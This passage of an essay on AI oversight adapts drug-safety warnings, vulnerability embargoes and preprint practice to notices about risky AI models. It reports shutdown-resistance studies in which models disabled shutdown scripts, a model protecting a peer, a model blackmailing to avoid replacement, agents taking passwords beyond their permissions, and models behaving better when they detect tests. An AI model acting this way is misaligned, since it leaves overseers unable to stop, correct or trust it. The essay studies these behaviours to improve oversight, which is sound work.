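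The trials were randomised, so they provided much stronger evidence than side-effect reports. But untreated depression also leads to suicide, so the warning could do harm if it discouraged treatment. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) studied patients in 11 American health plans. They estimated that in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower than it would have been if earlier trends had continued. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22% higher. Deaths by suicide did not change.

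Catherine Barber and colleagues at Harvard objected that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no increase in self-harm among young people. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the stronger studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and increased suicidal behaviour. Soumerai and Lu had also worked on the earlier study, so the review is not independent support for it. The fall in treatment is better established than the rise in harm.

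The dispute shows that the threshold formula is wrong to assume that a correct warning always prevents some loss. If frightened parents reject a treatment that would have helped, *B* can be negative even though the warning is true. More evidence about the side effect would not fix that. The FDA would have had to change its advice, for instance by telling doctors to see young patients more often instead of leaving families to decide whether the drug was too dangerous.

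### Acetaminophen and autism

On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol (acetaminophen, also called paracetamol), saying it increased their babies' risk of autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* recounts that the FDA planned a milder change to the label, about a "possible" association. In a letter to doctors that day, the agency acknowledged that nobody had established that acetaminophen caused autism.

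*Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* cites a review of 46 studies, most of which linked taking paracetamol (acetaminophen) in pregnancy with developmental disorders in children. But women take the drug for fever, pain and infections, which might themselves affect a baby, and genes shared within families might also explain the link.

Researchers can remove much of this problem by comparing siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. A Swedish team led by Viktor Ahlqvist did this in 2024 with records of about 2.5 million children. In the whole group, children whose mothers used acetaminophen had a 5% higher rate of autism. Among siblings, the difference disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 0.98. The best evidence against the link was available more than a year before the announcement.

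Doctors and patients reacted immediately. Jeremy Faust and Michael Barnett used earlier trends to predict how many acetaminophen orders emergency departments would have placed for pregnant patients without the announcement. Actual orders up to 7 December were 10% lower than predicted, and those in the first month were 16% lower, according to Cobern (2026). Epocrates' *Rx orders shift* (2026) adds that the gap reached 20% in the third week. These figures imply that the gap shrank to roughly 6% after the first month. The Public's Radio reported that orders for comparable women who were not pregnant did not change, so a general shortage or a seasonal dip is an unlikely explanation.

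The officials had also promoted leucovorin, a form of vitamin B9, as an autism treatment. Prescriptions for children rose by about 71%. Faust and Barnett did not measure health outcomes, but Psychiatric News notes that untreated fever can endanger a fetus and that some other painkillers increase the risk of bleeding.

Later research has further weakened the case for the warning. Cunningham (2026), in *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*, reported on another sibling comparison in June. Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*, described an October review in which the apparent risk shrank when the reviewers excluded weaker studies. The Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine still recommends acetaminophen as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy, according to *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* in The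 Highland County Press.

In the announcement, the president gave categorical advice and did not present the question as open, so it was not an interim warning and is a poor argument against issuing them. It is a better argument for controlling who delivers the message, because the FDA's written caveats were accurate but patients mostly heard the president. An AI overseer could face the same problem if a minister or chief executive summarised its careful notice as "this model is dangerous".

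### Applying the lessons to AI

An AI overseer could adopt much of the FDA's procedure with little change. It could set a deadline for deciding whether to publish, reconsider each decision not to publish when new evidence arrives, and publicize any withdrawal as prominently as the original warning. Contacting the developer before publication is also useful, provided the developer can correct factual errors but not block the notice.

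The UK AI Security Institute's notice of August 2026 would have met most of the FDA's standards, since it came within a week and stated clearly what the institute didn't know. The FDA's requirement of a causal link is harder to apply. In medicine, "cause" means that the device produced the harm, and by that standard the institute had established cause once it knew that the agent had submitted the malicious code. It lacked only an explanation, which the FDA doesn't require before a warning, just as nobody yet knows exactly how some common drugs work.

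Updates twice a year would be too slow for AI. Vioxx tablets didn't change between 1999 and 2004, so five years of evidence all concerned one product, but AI developers replace or alter their models within months. The institute's follow-up took 80 days, and by then the institute was already testing several newer models. If an overseer took three years to close a concern, as the FDA sometimes does, the model would probably have left the market, and the result would help only if its successors behaved the same way.

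Overseers also lack anything like FAERS. AI systems have more users than almost any drug, but no public body collects users' reports of misbehaviour on that scale, and people may not notice when an agent uses a password it shouldn't. Developers, however, have records that drug regulators lack. They can count all of a model's sessions as well as those in which it misbehaved, so they can calculate a true rate instead of a ratio of reports. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is an example. Overseers could state in an interim warning which of these records would settle the question.

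The biggest difference between medicine and AI oversight is that medicine has an agreed way to settle disputes about safety. Pfizer, the FDA and most doctors accepted that a trial such as EAGLES could decide whether varenicline was dangerous, and the FDA had the power to require it. AI overseers have no such power and no test that everyone accepts. Volunteers in a drug trial do not know whether they are taking the drug, but an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, as the newer Claude models may have done.

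An overseer should not use the FDA's 78% as its estimate of *p*, because experienced staff selected those signals with the same methods over many years. The figure also measures how often signals led to action rather than how often they were correct. An overseer could start to build its own figure by keeping a public list of its signals, as Congress required the FDA to do, and recording how it resolved each one.

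## Telling the developer first, with a deadline

A public notice about a software flaw is riskier than an FDA notice about a drug's side effect, because attackers may exploit the flaw before its maker has fixed it. Security researchers therefore usually practise coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maker and publish it after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. The private period is called an embargo.

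### From private report to publication

Google Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies. Under the rules that Google Project Zero (2019) publishes and updates, a case goes through these steps:

1. Private report. The team sends the maker a detailed technical description, which includes the date on which the team will publish.
2. Acknowledgement. The maker checks the report and replies. If it says that it cannot or will not fix the flaw, the team publishes the details with its own assessment of the reply.
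3. Fix. The maker writes a patch, a small change to the software. The team often suggests one and checks the maker's version, since first attempts have sometimes been incomplete or created a new flaw.
4. Publication. If users can get the patch within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days for them to install it and then publishes.
5. Publication anyway. If the 90 days run out first, the team publishes without a patch.

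A researcher who wants help can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC explains in *An Overview of the Coordination Process* that its staff try to verify a report before they contact the maker. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they lack the time.

### Why the maker doesn't choose the date

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Such delays matter mainly because attackers regularly find the same flaws on their own.

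Another reason, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000), is that without an orderly route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they have to publish them to force the maker to act. CERT/CC set its own 45-day limit in October 2000, and it still applies.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| Extension | Negotiable, and longer if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system | Up to 14 days, if the maker commits to a fix in that time |
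| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably sooner, with no fixed number of days | 7 days |
| Others told during the embargo | Trusted experts, sponsors, other makers and critical infrastructure at risk | Nobody, by default |

Exploited flaws have a shorter limit because, once attackers know about a flaw, an embargo mainly hides it from the people who need to defend themselves.

Both organisations make exceptions to their limits. Google extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 Project Zero cases. One was Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processors from several makers, which took 216 days. Four others were flaws that attackers were already using, and three of those took about 100 days instead of seven.

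Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw makes little difference to attackers in the short term. A typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and anyone able to build the rest could usually find another flaw to use. However, an analysis of 473 exploited flaws by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that criminals got a head start when someone published working attack code before a patch existed, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*. The two claims are compatible, because attack code is much more useful to a criminal than a description. The analysis also left out flaws that nobody exploited, so it cannot show how often publication does no harm.

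### Whether deadlines speed up fixes

Makers usually meet Project Zero's deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) within the 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One maker responded 40% faster over seven years, and another began issuing security updates twice as often. But these are Project Zero's own examples, and some makers might have improved without a deadline.

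*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested the effect of disclosure with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. Disclosure made software makers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC was not handling, perhaps because they had closer contact with CERT/CC or valued its analysis.

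The result is fragile because nobody randomly assigned which flaws were made public and which were kept private. A blogger reanalysed the study's data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016). In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, makers patched public flaws more slowly than private ones. The blogger thinks this is because researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first.

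After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that private disclosure made patches take about 35% longer. But the coefficient for private disclosure is positive, which in this kind of model normally means that patches arrive sooner. Either the blogger labelled the variable backwards or the model contradicts the conclusion. The model also fits the data poorly. The reanalysis is therefore a reason for caution about the 29 days, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

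Secrecy doesn't stop attacks either. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006) that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until the flaws were published, then fell quickly. Patching a flaw that the public didn't know about caused a spike in attacks, probably because attackers study patches to learn what they repair, so the maker can reveal a flaw just by fixing it.

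### Project Zero's early notices

A patch protects people only once it reaches their devices. If the flaw is in a chip's software, for example, the chip maker sends its fix to phone makers, and each phone maker has to build it into its own update. The phone makers may not know a fix is coming.

Project Zero began a trial on 29 July 2025 to reduce this delay. The team now tells the public that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so (Willis, 2025). It names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. One entry from 30 October 2026 contains little more than "Apple", "Image Codecs" and a deadline of 28 January 2027.

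This resembles an interim warning, except that Project Zero has usually confirmed that the flaw exists and is withholding the details, while an overseer with a signal may not have the details yet.

Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on makers but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that about half of the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

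Willis had anticipated some of this. He expected more public attention to unfixed flaws, and accepted that the notices would be a nuisance for makers whose products no other company builds on. But he thought such makers were now a minority of Project Zero's recipients, and that people are no longer alarmed that software has flaws.

Readers can roughly check the results against the team's public lists. In the table, a flaw is late if the developer took more than 90 days to fix it or had not fixed it by the deadline.

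| When the team reported the flaws | Flaws | Late |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025, mostly before the trial | 1,927 | 15% |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 37% |
| January to early August 2026 | 46 | 20% |

The later rows come from Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* (updated March 2026) and *Reporting Transparency* (updated 3 November). They show no sign that early notices led makers to release fixes faster, but the numbers are small and the products differ from year to year. Nine of the 14 late fixes in the 2025 group also arrived within two weeks of the deadline.

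The trial's main aim was to get fixes to users sooner, but the lists show little about whether it did. For 46 of the 57 reports closed in 2026, they give "Unknown" as the date the first user's device received protection. As for favouritism, five of the six flaws overdue on 3 November were in Google's own Android or Pixel products. Two of them had been waiting 231 days.

An AI overseer could not rely on Willis's argument that nobody finds such notices alarming. Readers know that every large program has flaws, so they learn almost nothing from "we reported a flaw in Windows." But a notice that a government institute had reported a concern about a particular AI model would make headlines, and people would guess at the details. The overseer's notice should therefore state how serious the concern might be and what users can do.

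### Europe's staged reports

The European Union has made early reporting compulsory for some software problems. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Organisations that look after open-source software must also report if they are involved in developing such products, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

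European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out three stages:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited flaw | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month |

The manufacturer reports once, through an online platform. The report goes to the national computer security response team in the country where the company has its main base and, except in very unusual cases, to ENISA at the same time. The national team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it can delay this on security grounds, and the public is not told at any of these steps.

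An AI overseer could report to governments in the same stages. The first report doesn't have to explain the cause, because a manufacturer can't be expected to know it within 24 hours. But the duty begins only when someone is exploiting the flaw or a severe incident has occurred, so it would not have covered four suspicious test runs in 200. AI laws have their own rules on reporting incidents.

The system is too new for anyone to judge whether it makes products safer. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) confirms that the platform was live by 14 September. Companies had little time to prepare. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026), notes that ENISA added a glossary of the form's fields only on 5 September, six days before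 the duty began. Ireland's cybersecurity centre has an emergency email address for reports, but companies may use it only when ENISA has declared the platform offline (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

### More flaws than makers can fix

AI models now find software flaws too, as OpenAI's Astra did while taking a test. An embargo depends on the maker being able to fix the reported flaws before the deadline, and a large batch of reports can make that impossible. If a volunteer project that can fix 10 flaws a month receives 100 reports on one day, with a 90-day deadline, it will have fixed 30 by the deadline, and the finder will publish the other 70 unfixed.

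Project Zero's list for 2026 shows how suddenly such a load can arrive, although the entries don't show whether a person or an AI found each flaw. By 3 November the team had listed 107 reports for the year, including 56 filed since 25 August. Of those 56, 43 went to Apple. Apple received 22 reports in four days in August. By early November it had fixed eight of them and had about three weeks left before the deadlines for the other 14.

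Longer embargoes would give makers more time, but AI also makes secrets harder to keep. If ten groups are searching the same program and each has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw within 90 days, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will find it. Attackers can also use AI to work out what a patch fixes. A commenter on Schneier's post warned of this in 2025 and doubted that waiting 90 days was still safe. Project Zero's argument that publication barely helps attackers depends on how much work it takes to turn a report into an attack, and AI reduces that work.

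So the same technology gives makers a reason to want more than 90 days and users a reason to want fewer, and changing the deadline cannot satisfy both. Finders could instead report the most dangerous flaws first, spread out the rest and send a tested fix with each report. Makers would still have to review the fixes, but reviewing them is usually quicker than writing them.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

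Someone who finds a problem in an AI model may not know where to report it. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports.

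The researchers also saw little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. Anyone who wants to tell every affected developer has to fill in a separate form for each.

FLARE-AI is a free reporting tool meant to solve this. The person reporting a flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise the person answers at least six required questions and can then send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The tool keeps no central copy of the report.

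Drawing partly on work that Longpre and others published in 2025, Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone or involve an attacker. An agent that takes passwords without permission would qualify, although many programmes for reporting security flaws would reject a report of it as out of scope.

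FLARE-AI's creators acknowledge that they do not know whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. They have tried early versions with security researchers but have not compared the results with existing systems. The tool also leaves the reporter to decide what happens next. A developer can still ignore a well-organised report, so the reporter also needs a deadline.

### Where AI dangers differ from software flaws

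JFrog could repair the flaw in Artifactory, but that did not change the tendency of OpenAI's agents to look for ways around restrictions. A developer may have no patch for a tendency that comes from training, and may only be able to limit what the model can reach, monitor it more closely or withdraw it.

After a developer retrains a model, an overseer may struggle to confirm that the problem is gone, because the model may behave well only when it detects signs of a test. The overseer and the developer should agree in advance on what will count as a fix, and the evidence for it should include records of real use. If no fix is possible, the overseer has no reason to wait for one. Project Zero publishes when a maker refuses to fix a flaw, and an overseer could do the same while withholding any method that would help an attacker.

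When several developers' models may share the danger, the overseer can tell the other developers too, as CERT/CC does, or tell only the one responsible, as Google Project Zero does. Project Zero has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. If each developer has a 3% chance of leaking the finding during an embargo, telling eight developers raises the chance of a leak to 22%. But the customers of a developer that isn't told remain exposed. The overseer should usually tell every developer whose model it has reason to suspect on the same day, and give them all the same deadline so that the slowest developer doesn't determine when the others' customers find out.

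An unreleased system has no customers to protect, but it can still harm outsiders. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was still training the model that did most of the damage. An embargo on an unreleased system should end before the developer releases it, and sooner if the developer is already using it in ways that could harm outsiders.

An embargo makes least sense when a finding calls for a decision rather than a repair. Suppose an overseer finds that a model gives sound medical advice in most cases but talks some patients out of seeing a doctor. Whether hospitals should use it depends on how they weigh its benefits against that danger. The developer can supply facts, but it has no special right to make the choice. During a 90-day embargo, it could sign contracts with hospitals that didn't know about the problem. A day or two is enough for the developer to correct factual errors in the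 report, as the FDA allows drug makers to do.

### An embargo with dates

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the tester from the password example decides to report the four runs in 200 to the developer. The agent is already on sale, and the developer can probably reduce the problem by restricting the agent's access to passwords. A 45-day embargo could run like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The overseer sends the developer all 200 transcripts, the test conditions and the publication date. A government institute gets a copy. |
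| 4 March | The developer confirms receipt and names the person responsible. |
| 8 March | The overseer publishes a short notice naming the product, the concern, a simple precaution and the date of the full report. |
| 31 March | The developer reports what its usage records show and what it has changed. The overseer starts a new test with different tasks. |
| 15 April | The overseer publishes its findings, the developer's reply and the new test results, whether or not the problem is fixed. |
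| 29 April | Final date if the developer has committed to releasing a fix by then. |

The private report has already reduced the harm from waiting, so the overseer should be more certain of the danger before it issues a public warning stronger than the 8 March notice.

The two sides also agree at the start on what will end the embargo early:

- The behaviour turns up in a real office. The overseer makes sure that the business hears the same day, and tells the public within seven days.
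- The finding leaks, or someone else publishes it. The overseer publishes what it knows at once, apart from details that would help an attacker.
- The developer misses the date for confirming receipt, refuses to act or publicly denies the problem. The overseer publishes after giving one day's notice.
- The developer plans to offer the agent to many more customers. The overseer publishes before it does.
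- The developer releases a fix that passes the new test. The overseer publishes then instead of waiting for 15 April.

Suppose that on 18 March the developer searches its records, finds two customers whose agents took passwords, and tells both that day. The overseer must now publish by 25 March, three weeks earlier than planned, even though it still doesn't know what causes the behaviour. If the search instead shows that the four runs came from a quirk of the test, the overseer should withdraw the concern straight away.

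The 45-day deadline comes from CERT/CC, and no study has established the right length for AI. Ninety days would be hard to defend for a model already on sale, because the developer might replace the model before the public learned what was wrong with it. Seven days would often be too short for the developer to search its records and the overseer to repeat the test.

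## Publishing before peer review

Even with a deadline for publishing, an overseer has to decide how much checking to do first. Scientists' usual check is peer review, in which a journal asks other experts to assess a paper before publishing it. In biomedicine this usually takes more than five months, according to *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*, and by then an AI developer may have replaced its model. Medical researchers had a similar problem in early 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading much faster than journals could publish. Many released their papers first and went through review later.

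### What a preprint server checks

A preprint is a research paper that its authors put online before peer review. The main server for medical preprints is medRxiv. Its screeners check that a submission is a research study, that the authors haven't plagiarised it, and that they have declared their funding, conflicts of interest and ethical approval. They may also reject a paper that could endanger public health if it were wrong. They do not judge whether a paper's conclusions are right. medRxiv labels each preprint as not peer-reviewed and warns that it "should not be used to guide clinical practice".

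Peer reviewers, usually two or three specialists, can ask for further analyses or more modest conclusions. But they rarely repeat the experiment or see the raw data. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed paper that linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to deaths among COVID-19 patients. Three of its authors retracted it within two weeks because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the hospital records, would not let independent reviewers see them.

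### How well early papers held up

The argument for speed was strong. *Changes in health communication in the age of COVID-19* cites an estimate that 93% of the studies about the SARS outbreak came out after it had ended. Within ten months of the first confirmed COVID-19 case, researchers had released more than 125,000 papers, over 30,000 of them on preprint servers. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, also found that people read, cited and shared COVID-19 preprints more than other preprints on medRxiv and its sister server for biology, bioRxiv.

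Most of the early papers that reached a journal changed little before publication. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 180 preprints with their published versions. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, and most of those changes did not alter the overall message.

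These figures probably make preprints look more reliable than they are. The sample contains only papers that journals had published by the end of April 2020, so it leaves out every preprint that journals rejected or its authors abandoned. The median COVID-19 paper also went from submission to acceptance in six days, and reviewers with so little time may ask for few changes even when a paper needs them.

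### A steroid and a supposed link to HIV

On 16 June 2020, researchers running RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, announced in a press release that the cheap steroid dexamethasone saved lives. It cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among others receiving oxygen. Britain approved the treatment that day. A preprint followed within a week, and a journal article on 17 July. The article reported that 29.3% of ventilated patients had died on dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. A hospital that waited the 31 days for the article could expect about 12 extra deaths per 100 ventilated patients it treated in the meantime.

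On 31 January 2020, researchers in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv reporting that four short stretches of the coronavirus's spike protein resembled parts of HIV. They wrote that this was unlikely to be a coincidence. Other scientists searched public databases and found that such short sequences match many unrelated organisms, and the researchers withdrew the paper on 2 February. But the error was still reaching new audiences in April, when Luc Montagnier, who had won a Nobel Prize for helping to discover HIV, told French television that someone had inserted HIV sequences into the virus.

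Neither announcement had gone through peer review. RECOVERY had randomly assigned more than 6,000 patients to dexamethasone or usual care, so the researchers knew what happened without the drug. The Delhi group had not established how often such short matches occur by chance, a check that others could do within hours. An overseer that needs to publish quickly can skip peer review much more safely than it can skip comparing its evidence with a baseline.

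### Do AI models resist being shut down?

In late May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, announced on X that OpenAI models had sabotaged attempts to switch them off. The researchers had given each model simple maths problems and warned it partway through that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled or altered the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", o3 still did so in seven.

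Critics objected that the model had conflicting orders, since it could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade's full account, published in July as *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), reported that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of tests when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

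The researchers also looked for signs that the models wanted to survive. Every model they tested resisted shutdown more when told it would "never run again" afterwards. But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, and wrote that the results were hard to interpret.

#### The reanalysis

That same month, two Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts and ran it on their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, defined compliance strictly. The model had to request the next problem immediately, which would trigger the shutdown, and even stopping to look at a file counted as a failure.

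| Version of the test (1,000 runs each) | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown matters more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The wording that worked on Gemini also stopped the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. In the control condition, shown in the last row, the models had no task left to protect and did not resist. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule one out.

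The successful wording both set the priority and explained how to comply, so this test can't separate their effects. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. When the researchers tried Palisade's clearer wordings in their own version of the test, some resistance remained, so "clear" instructions evidently vary in how well they work.

A commenter raised a deeper objection. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system with almost any goal will resist shutdown because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths is resisting shutdown for that reason, whether or not it values its own survival. One of the researchers replied that protecting a single assigned task is weaker evidence than a general habit of self-preservation, and that the test showed no sign of that habit. Both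 can be right, but whether an agent stops matters more than its motive to someone trying to stop it.

#### Where the matter stands

Palisade's later paper covered 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% once the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophes, because the task was harmless and most of the persistent resistance came from one model.

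Newer results depend just as much on how prompts are worded. Elstner summarises a study in which agents in four realistic settings could act to preserve themselves or gain resources. They almost never did so under ordinary prompts, but often did when researchers added text designed to encourage independence and pursuit of a goal. Such text may not explain all behaviour of this kind, though. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes experiments at two Californian universities that did not use it. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when it knew of another model it had worked with, compared with 1% when it did not.

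*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether agents stop when asked. The researchers inserted a stop request into recorded work sessions and gave the agent a way to verify that the request was genuine. Over 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. The open model Qwen 3.8 27B had the worst result, failing to comply in 11.7% of cases on command-line tasks.

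When Anthropic's Fable 5 had no way to verify stop requests, the rate at which it ignored them rose from 0% to 23% on the same tasks. This may partly reflect good security. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored genuine requests, obeyed 26. The agents that kept working mostly gave no reason, doubted the request or put the task first. A wish to survive was not among the main categories, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

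Repeated tests have confirmed Palisade's May 2025 claim that some models would sabotage a shutdown. Nobody has established that the models do this to survive. A warning that reported only the sabotage would have needed no correction.

### The ransomware paper

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the cybersecurity company Safe Security released *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) as a working paper, the business-school equivalent of a preprint. Its main claim is in its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

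The paper circulated for more than six months before anyone seriously challenged it in public. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont then wrote that attackers still mostly got in through stolen passwords or unpatched devices. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that MIT "should be deeply ashamed". Another security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, ridiculed the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT took the paper down and said a revised version was on the way.

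One experienced incident responder could have raised Beaumont's objection before publication, probably after an afternoon with the draft. The authors had particular reason to ask for such a review, because a company that sells protection against cyberattacks benefits when the threat looks large.

### "Lessons from a Chimp"

In July 2025, while Palisade and Google DeepMind were arguing about shutdown, 12 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute criticised the wider field of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its makers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

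Those attempts produced some famous anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

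Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. In one study of models cheating at chess, for example, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which might just have been bad moves. They suggest repeating shutdown tests with a harmless story that contains the same conflict. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better may waver between them, which nobody would interpret as a threat to humanity.

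Several researchers replied to the critics in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research felt the critics had grouped his work with weaker studies, although they had praised its control condition. Sören Mindermann agreed that the field needed better experimental design but argued that it also needed quicker, less rigorous exploration because AI changes so fast.

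Aengus Lynch defended an Anthropic experiment in which models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid replacement. He said his team had deliberately closed off the harmless alternatives to show people what the risk looked like, and that the model could still have accepted being replaced. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne accepts that one striking case can prove a behaviour is possible, but he argues that researchers need to know how often it happens to decide how much money and attention it deserves. He also warns that a field known for frightening demonstrations may lose its credibility.

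Summerfield and colleagues accept that early release is sometimes justified, because a study could become obsolete while researchers run every control condition. But they reject the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They are right that the severity of a danger should not raise the estimate of its probability, though it can still lower the threshold for issuing a warning.

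### Which checks take days

The shutdown dispute suggests how quickly an overseer can check a finding. In December 2025, one participant in a course project repeated both sides' tests on o4-mini in a week while working full-time. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's. Even 20 runs with the new wording would have been informative, because if it had made no difference, the chance of seeing no resistance would have been about 4%.

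A second reader should also judge the transcripts without knowing the first reader's judgments. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had AI judges score the same set of model answers. The share of answers that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on how it treated borderline scores.

| Check | What it can reveal | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| A second reader scores the transcripts | The first reader misjudged what happened | Days |
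| A control run removes the conflict or pressure | The model behaves this way only under pressure | Days |
| A new run uses clearer instructions | The model misunderstood what the testers wanted | Days |
| Testers try many other tasks and models | The behaviour is specific to one test | Weeks or months |
| The developer searches records of real use | The behaviour is absent or rare outside tests | Weeks or months |
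| Researchers trace the behaviour to training | The first explanation was wrong | Months, if ever |

An overseer should normally complete the first three steps before issuing an interim warning. If people are already exposed, it can publish the results of the first step and give a date for the other two. The UK AI Security Institute did roughly this in August 2026, leaving the reworded instructions for its October study.

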